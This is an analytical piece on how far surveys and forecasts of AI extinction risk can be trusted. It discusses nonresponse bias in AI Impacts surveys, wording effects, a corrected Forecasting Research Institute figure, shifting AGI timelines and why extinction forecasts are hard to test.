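Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey, and about 10% did in 2024. In the 2024 survey, about 760 people, fewer than 4% of those invited, gave a probability of at least 10%. Nobody knows what those who didn't respond would have said, and if worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results overstate the concern in the field.

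AI Impacts gives fairly good evidence that the extinction estimates in its 2023 survey probably aren't due to very worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so the extinction questions didn't drive many away. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines had the same median of 5% as everyone else. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher estimates but were less likely to respond, which would have lowered the survey's estimates. The survey still doesn't represent AI companies, however. Portfolio reports that the latest sample probably has too few researchers from the leading ones, because they now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses.

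The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the extinction questions for promoting the idea they ask about. Showing that the respondents are typical doesn't answer this criticism, because leading questions can influence typical people too. In an extreme case of how much the form of a question can matter, Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. A full million-fold drop would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

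AI Impacts says that this result has appeared only once, as far as it knows, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. It also argues that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt they had to give a whole number would say 0% or 1%, not 5%. This argument is convincing for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work. Still, an answer that could depend so heavily on how someone asks the question probably isn't a precise belief that people already held.

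In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute misreported its own result, originally saying that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a correction, the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. An expert who was certain of that share would also be certain that most of the panel would not call progress rapid, so the figure can't be read as the probability of rapid progress.

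AI researchers have a poor record of predicting their own field. In the 2016 survey, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. When AI Impacts asked a similar-sounding question in 2024, about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a similar difference in wording had moved the 2023 answer by more than 69 years.

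The tournament's forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July of that year. This doesn't prove that the forecasters underestimated the danger, because intelligent machines might be easy to control. But experts on the institute's current panel think rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would. If they have been underestimating progress, they should probably raise their estimates of the risk.

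Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against hundreds of similar cases, as a 10% chance of rain can, and humanity's survival won't show whose forecast was right. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the tournament experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% were equally likely to be correct. If people are still here in 2100, that person's confidence in the experts' figure should fall only from 50% to about 49.3%, because both groups expected humanity to survive. Williams's reported estimate of 70% within three years is much easier to test. Suppose someone starts with even odds between his estimate and no risk at all. If there is no regulation or slowdown and people are still alive in September 2029, that person's confidence in his estimate should fall to 23%.
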